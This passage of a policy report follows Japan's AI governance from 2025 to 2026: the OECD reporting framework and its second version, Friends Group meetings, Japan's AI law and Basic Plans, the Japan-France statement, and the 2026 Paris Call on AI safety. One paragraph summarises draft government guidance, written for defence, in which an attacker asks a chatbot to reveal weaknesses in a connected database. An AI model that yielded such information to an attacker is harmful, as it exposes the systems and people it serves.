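CAIDP objected to the framework's voluntary basis, telling the G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked for enforceable rules, but welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) defends voluntary reporting, arguing that a common format helps people compare companies' measures and supports more consistent expectations across borders. This is a reasonable argument for a shared questionnaire, but it does not address CAIDP's concern about what happens when a company stays away or breaks its promises.

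The lack of verification is harder to defend, and Bogen and colleagues concluded that stronger checks on the information would make the framework more effective. Besides reading the 24 reports, they collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for developers and civil society groups. Unlike the OECD and the Tokyo researchers, they sought out people who had not reported or barely knew the scheme.

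Ema and colleagues agree that accuracy matters but would leave external audits to separate schemes. They are particularly wary of rankings. When they showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some attendees objected strongly. The fear is that companies would write their answers to score well and stop admitting weaknesses. This fear has some basis, since Preferred Networks' answer on red-teaming would have lowered its score. However, many attendees worked for companies that such a ranking would have covered. Checking whether companies' statements are true also does not require ranking the companies.

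Comparison was one of the framework's stated purposes, but the first round's reports were hard to compare. By Bogen and colleagues' count, 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. According to the Tokyo handbook, the OECD published the reports as PDF files that were difficult to search, and when a company updated its report the old version disappeared, so readers could not see what had changed. The framework's flexibility, the usual defence of its design, let very different organisations take part, but it also meant that OpenAI and a school had to answer the same questions about protecting model weights.

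The effort of reporting was a further problem for small firms. Interviewees called the questionnaire long and repetitive, and the Tokyo researchers proposed removing the overlaps. In the handbook, Ema and colleagues point out that the framework requires no audit and that a small firm can keep its answers short. Kenta Oono of Preferred Networks wrote there that reporting had helped the company's business teams explain its governance to clients, and had given a smaller developer a say in discussions that large corporations usually dominate. But only six of the first 24 organisations had fewer than 250 employees. This is weak evidence that the effort deterred small firms, because they may not have heard of the framework, but it gives little sign that reporting attracted them.

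### Version 2.0

The OECD secretariat presented ideas for a revision in November 2025, including ready-made answer options and different questions for different kinds of organisation. After a pilot in seven countries, the OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 at an event in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers (OECD, 2026).

The seven sections remain, but some of the questions are new. MIC, which published a guide for Japanese organisations in June 2026, says respondents now choose from set answers and add free text. The form also separates companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them and organisations that only use AI, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Microsoft had asked for this kind of division in the Tokyo handbook. The OECD also took account of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and let organisations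 refer to tools in its existing online catalogue.

These changes address much of the criticism about cost and comparison, but the OECD still states that it does not review or verify reports before publishing them. Set answers could also make some weaknesses harder to spot. Preferred Networks' differing statements about red-teaming are visible only because the company had to answer in its own words.

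Uptake has been better than in the first round. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November, bringing the total to 60 reports from 44 organisations, 11 of them Japanese. Sixteen of the original 25 organisations reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the OECD displays their old and new reports side by side. Ten of the 19 newcomers were French, whereas the first round had included no French organisations. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which probably helped. Only two newcomers were Japanese, the health technology company Ubie and a firm called Cognisant.

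Pledges were a less reliable sign of who would report this time. MIC counted 57 organisations that had promised to use the new version, and about 21 of them had published a report by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among those that had not. Their previous reports were still online, although all were more than a year old and past the limit in the OECD's rules. The only answer available there on whether Preferred Networks had started red-teaming its language models was from April 2025.

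Several large developers, including xAI, Apple and Meta, have never reported, although Meta helped design the questionnaire. The French developer Mistral AI also helped design it and pledged in May 2026 to complete a report, but had not published one six months later.

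## What Japan did after Paris, 2025 to 2026

### The first Friends Group meeting

Japan's first large AI event after the Paris summit was the first in-person meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which MIC held in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. About 40 countries and regions sent senior officials. The group had 55 members by then, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025). Prime Minister Ishiba sent a video message for the opening.

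MIC wanted to use the meeting to cooperate more closely with developing countries, train their officials in AI policy, and get more developers to use the reporting framework, which it saw as the way to make the code of conduct effective. To help with this, Japan launched a Partners' Community of companies and organisations that attend meetings and supply information to member governments. Partners take on no financial or other obligations.

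The community had 16 founding partners: twelve companies, the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency JICA, and SaferAI, a French non-profit. All twelve companies had already pledged three weeks earlier to complete the OECD's questionnaire. By February 2026 the community had grown to 36 partners, compared with 25 reporting organisations, according to MIC.

Neither ministry mentioned the Paris statement in its account of the Tokyo meeting, although Japan had endorsed it sixteen days before.

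### The UN and developing countries

The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI governance, which the Paris signatories had backed, in New York on 25 September 2025. Akahori Takeshi, a senior foreign ministry official, said at the launch that Japan had engaged "proactively and constructively" in the negotiations that set it up. *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs* (Akahori, 2025) cites the Hiroshima AI Process as the basis for Japan's contribution at the UN and does not mention the Paris statement. Japan therefore supported the Dialogue as it had endorsed doing in Paris, though it would probably have done so anyway.

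Japan also offered help to developing countries, another subject of the Paris statement. Akahori told the UN that Japan was training foreign officials with material from the Hiroshima AI Process and had announced support for training 30,000 AI professionals in Africa. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists AI partnerships with India (August 2025), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (October) and Central Asia (December). This work fits the Paris statement well, but the ministry does not credit the statement for any of it. It describes the work as building "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the usual phrase of the Hiroshima AI Process.

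### The AI law and its guideline

Japan passed an AI law in 2025, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology. Under the act, the government's AI strategy headquarters adopted a guideline for the proper development and use of AI on December 19, and the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on December 23.

According to MIC's summary, the guideline is based on Article 13 of the law and follows the intent of "international norms". It covers everyone who develops or uses AI. Under the guideline, companies that offer AI products or services should consider that their systems may affect many people, and draw on international norms, technical standards and existing guidelines to manage them properly. The government describes this as encouraging "voluntary and proactive" efforts. A company could respond by following the code of conduct and reporting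 to the OECD, but the guideline does not require either.

MIC's summary does not specify which norms the government meant. The Hiroshima AI Process is the most likely main candidate, since a Japanese vice-minister told the UN in 2026 that it had produced the first international norms for advanced AI. The Paris statement would be little help to a company here because it contains no instructions for developers.

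In the Basic Plan, the government aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It adopted three principles: promoting innovation while dealing with risks, adapting policy quickly, and treating domestic and foreign policy as one. On governance, it planned to encourage companies' voluntary efforts and publicise the Article 13 guideline and similar ones.

Some of those other guidelines are much more specific. Around the turn of the year, MIC consulted the public on draft guidance for protecting AI systems against attack. In one example, an attacker asks a chatbot to reveal the weaknesses of a database connected to it. Possible defences, which a security team could test, include training the model to refuse such requests and checking both the question and the answer before sending the answer.

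On 10 July 2026, Sanae Takaichi, Ishiba's successor as prime minister, announced a draft of the second Basic Plan, less than seven months after the first. She warned that criminals could use powerful AI for cyberattacks, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. She promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and review the AI law and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI itself. This could eventually require developers to give officials access to their models, for example, but she did not announce any new duties for them. Most of her remarks were about public and private investment in robots and in AI for particular industries.

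### New Delhi and the second Friends Group meeting

Japan took part in the New Delhi summit of February 2026, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes the summit in its overview of AI diplomacy. The overview lists the main Hiroshima documents and several UN resolutions, but not the Paris statement or any declaration from the other three summits.

A month later, on 15 and 16 March, the Friends Group met in Tokyo for the second time. It had added the Philippines, Senegal and Peru over the winter and now had 66 members, 17 more than at its founding in May 2024. At the closing ceremony the organisers announced the Action Plan 2026, a set of voluntary activities for the following year (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony*, 2026).

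MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, an outline from before the ceremony, shows who was to do what:

| Activity | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework | OECD, MIC, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and online information on governance and transparency | MIC, Egypt's communications ministry, Singapore's media regulator and 15 partners, including Anthropic, Google and CAIDP |
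| A study of how the reporting framework fits with national ones | MIC, Singapore's media regulator, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Online examples of AI applied to social problems | MIC and 11 partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Courses on AI skills, infrastructure, small models and local-language applications | World Bank, MIC |
| Training for people in developing countries | JICA, Microsoft, GPAI, the Asian Productivity Organization |

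The third activity is the most relevant to Japan's original aim of interoperability. A company would have a practical reason to write an OECD report if it could use the report to meet part of another country's requirements. Oddly, the only partner listed for such a technical study is a South Korean school.

MIC is involved in five of the six activities. Only three other national governments have a task, none of them in the G7. More may have volunteered after MIC wrote the outline, but the outline suggests that most of the 66 members had joined in name only, and that Japan, companies and international bodies largely ran the programme.

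MIC justified the plan by citing the importance that the G7, the G20 and the AI summits placed on governance and on using AI. The AI summits could include Paris, but MIC did not mention the Paris statement.

### The Japan-France statement of April 2026

The clearest use of the Paris statement came on 1 April 2026, during Macron's visit to Tokyo, when he and Takaichi issued a joint statement on AI cooperation. It cited both the Paris statement and the Hiroshima AI Process, for different purposes.

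In the first part of the joint statement, on safety and international governance, they confirmed the importance of promoting an international framework for safe, secure and trustworthy AI in line with the Hiroshima AI Process. They agreed to coordinate in the G7, the G20, the OECD, GPAI and the UN, and to address security risks from the most influential AI models. They also called for more joint research by their two AI safety institutes, including on how to evaluate models. The Paris statement does not cover model testing, so it would have been a poor basis for this part.

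The second part is about economic security, research and supply chains. The leaders cited neither text there.

In the third part, under the English heading "AI for Good", they named the Paris statement in full and reaffirmed their commitment to jointly support and expand international efforts to develop inclusive, sustainable and accessible AI "in line with" it. They also called for more joint work on AI skills and capacity in other countries, and for stronger efforts to limit AI's environmental effects. They wanted more linguistic diversity in conversational AI and better technology for identifying AI-generated content. Most of these subjects were in the Paris statement too, though identifying AI-generated content also falls under action 7 of the code of conduct.

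This is good evidence that Japan still stood by the statement fourteen months after endorsing it, under a different prime minister, but weaker evidence that the statement changed what Japan did. France had hosted the Paris summit and had an obvious interest in maintaining support for its main text, and the leaders attached no budget, deadline or project to the commitment. They also discussed the benefits and problems of military AI, a subject the Paris signatories had excluded from the statement.

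The foreign ministry's one-page Japanese summary gives the statement less prominence. It still names the Hiroshima AI Process, but replaces the title of the Paris statement with a reference to "the results" of the summit France held in 2025. MIC's slides on the Paris summit had a similar emphasis.

### From the joint statement to a dialogue

The two leaders also agreed to hold regular talks between senior officials. Akahori and David Bertolotti of the French foreign ministry chaired the first talks in Paris on 19 June 2026. Officials discussed the strengthening of each country's own AI capabilities, cooperation in developing countries, and AI for security and dual-use (civil and military) purposes. Japan's defence ministry took part.

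The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions neither the Paris statement nor the Hiroshima AI Process by name. Officials talked about building "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in the Global South, which overlaps with both. But the dialogue's emphasis on national capabilities and security differed from the statement's themes of inclusion and sustainability.

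Companies joined for a second session. The Japanese side included Preferred Networks, SoftBank and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, and the French side included the cloud company Scaleway and Current AI. Japan agreed to set up a similar dialogue with Germany in October, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

### Japan and the initiatives launched in Paris

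Japan did not help found the public-interest platform that became Current AI. Its closest recorded link to the foundation is a memorandum of understanding between Current AI and the company Sakana AI. Macron and Takaichi welcomed the memorandum in their joint statement and expected it to help bring AI tools to other countries. The memorandum does not make the Japanese government a member or funder of Current AI.

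No participation by the Japanese government is on record in the foreign ministry's overview for any of the following:

- Current AI itself
- the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a French-led group concerned with AI's environmental effects
- the energy observatory run with the International Energy Agency
- the network of observatories on AI and employment

The overview does not list all of Japan's memberships, so Japan may have joined one or more of the four Paris initiatives. For example, Japan belongs to the International Energy Agency and may well supply data to the observatory through it. But the ministry included a week-long visit programme for officials from seven countries, so it would presumably also have mentioned a major role in one of the initiatives.

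### Plans for a summit in Japan

Japan had attended all four AI summits without hosting one. Takaichi wanted to hold one in Japan as soon as possible, and Macron welcomed and supported this in their April statement. Officials discussed the idea again at the June dialogue.

At the first full meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Onishi Yohei, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, announced that Japan would host a summit "at the earliest opportunity". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026) also records that he cited the Hiroshima AI Process, as Akahori had the year before, and discussed the summit plan with other governments. Three days later Takaichi told Onoda, the minister coordinating AI policy, to arrange the summit quickly with the countries concerned.

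Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after that in 2028. Japan would have to wait until 2029 to host, persuade one of them to share or give up its turn, or hold a separate event. Onishi met the Emirati AI minister in Geneva, but neither government announced a change of plan.

On 9 November 2026, at an online meeting organised by France, Takaichi repeated the aim of hosting a summit "at an early date", according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She gave no date or place.

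### Security and the second Paris declaration

The French meeting was about the security risks of advanced AI, which had become a larger concern for the G7 during 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the leaders' working lunch on AI at the Evian summit in June was still about introducing the technology safely, quickly and efficiently. On 20 October the digital ministers met online, and their chair issued a statement on the safety of frontier AI. Akinai (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* that one option was a high-level expert group.

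Takaichi told the French meeting that AI was creating new dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that governments had to deal with them together. Other participants included US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting's declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is far more specific than the Paris statement of 2025. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and said they would publish the non-sensitive results. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting their models down. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

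It is unclear whether Japan signed the 2026 Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone. The US is on neither list.

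Canada noted that the declaration was still open and the list "being updated", so Japan may have signed late. The Dutch text and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" in a list of urgent tasks. Canada's text does not, which suggests that the Dutch had a more recent copy and gives some support to a late signing. But the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, which is on Canada's, and a later list should include every earlier signatory. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. The following day Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi had not signed. Both journalists could have relied on the first list. It would be unsafe to count Japan as a signatory without confirmation from Tokyo.

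The declaration's signatories credited several efforts with preparing the ground for cooperation. They listed the Hiroshima process first and also included the Seoul summit's safety commitments and the G7 meeting in Evian. They did not mention the Paris statement of 2025.
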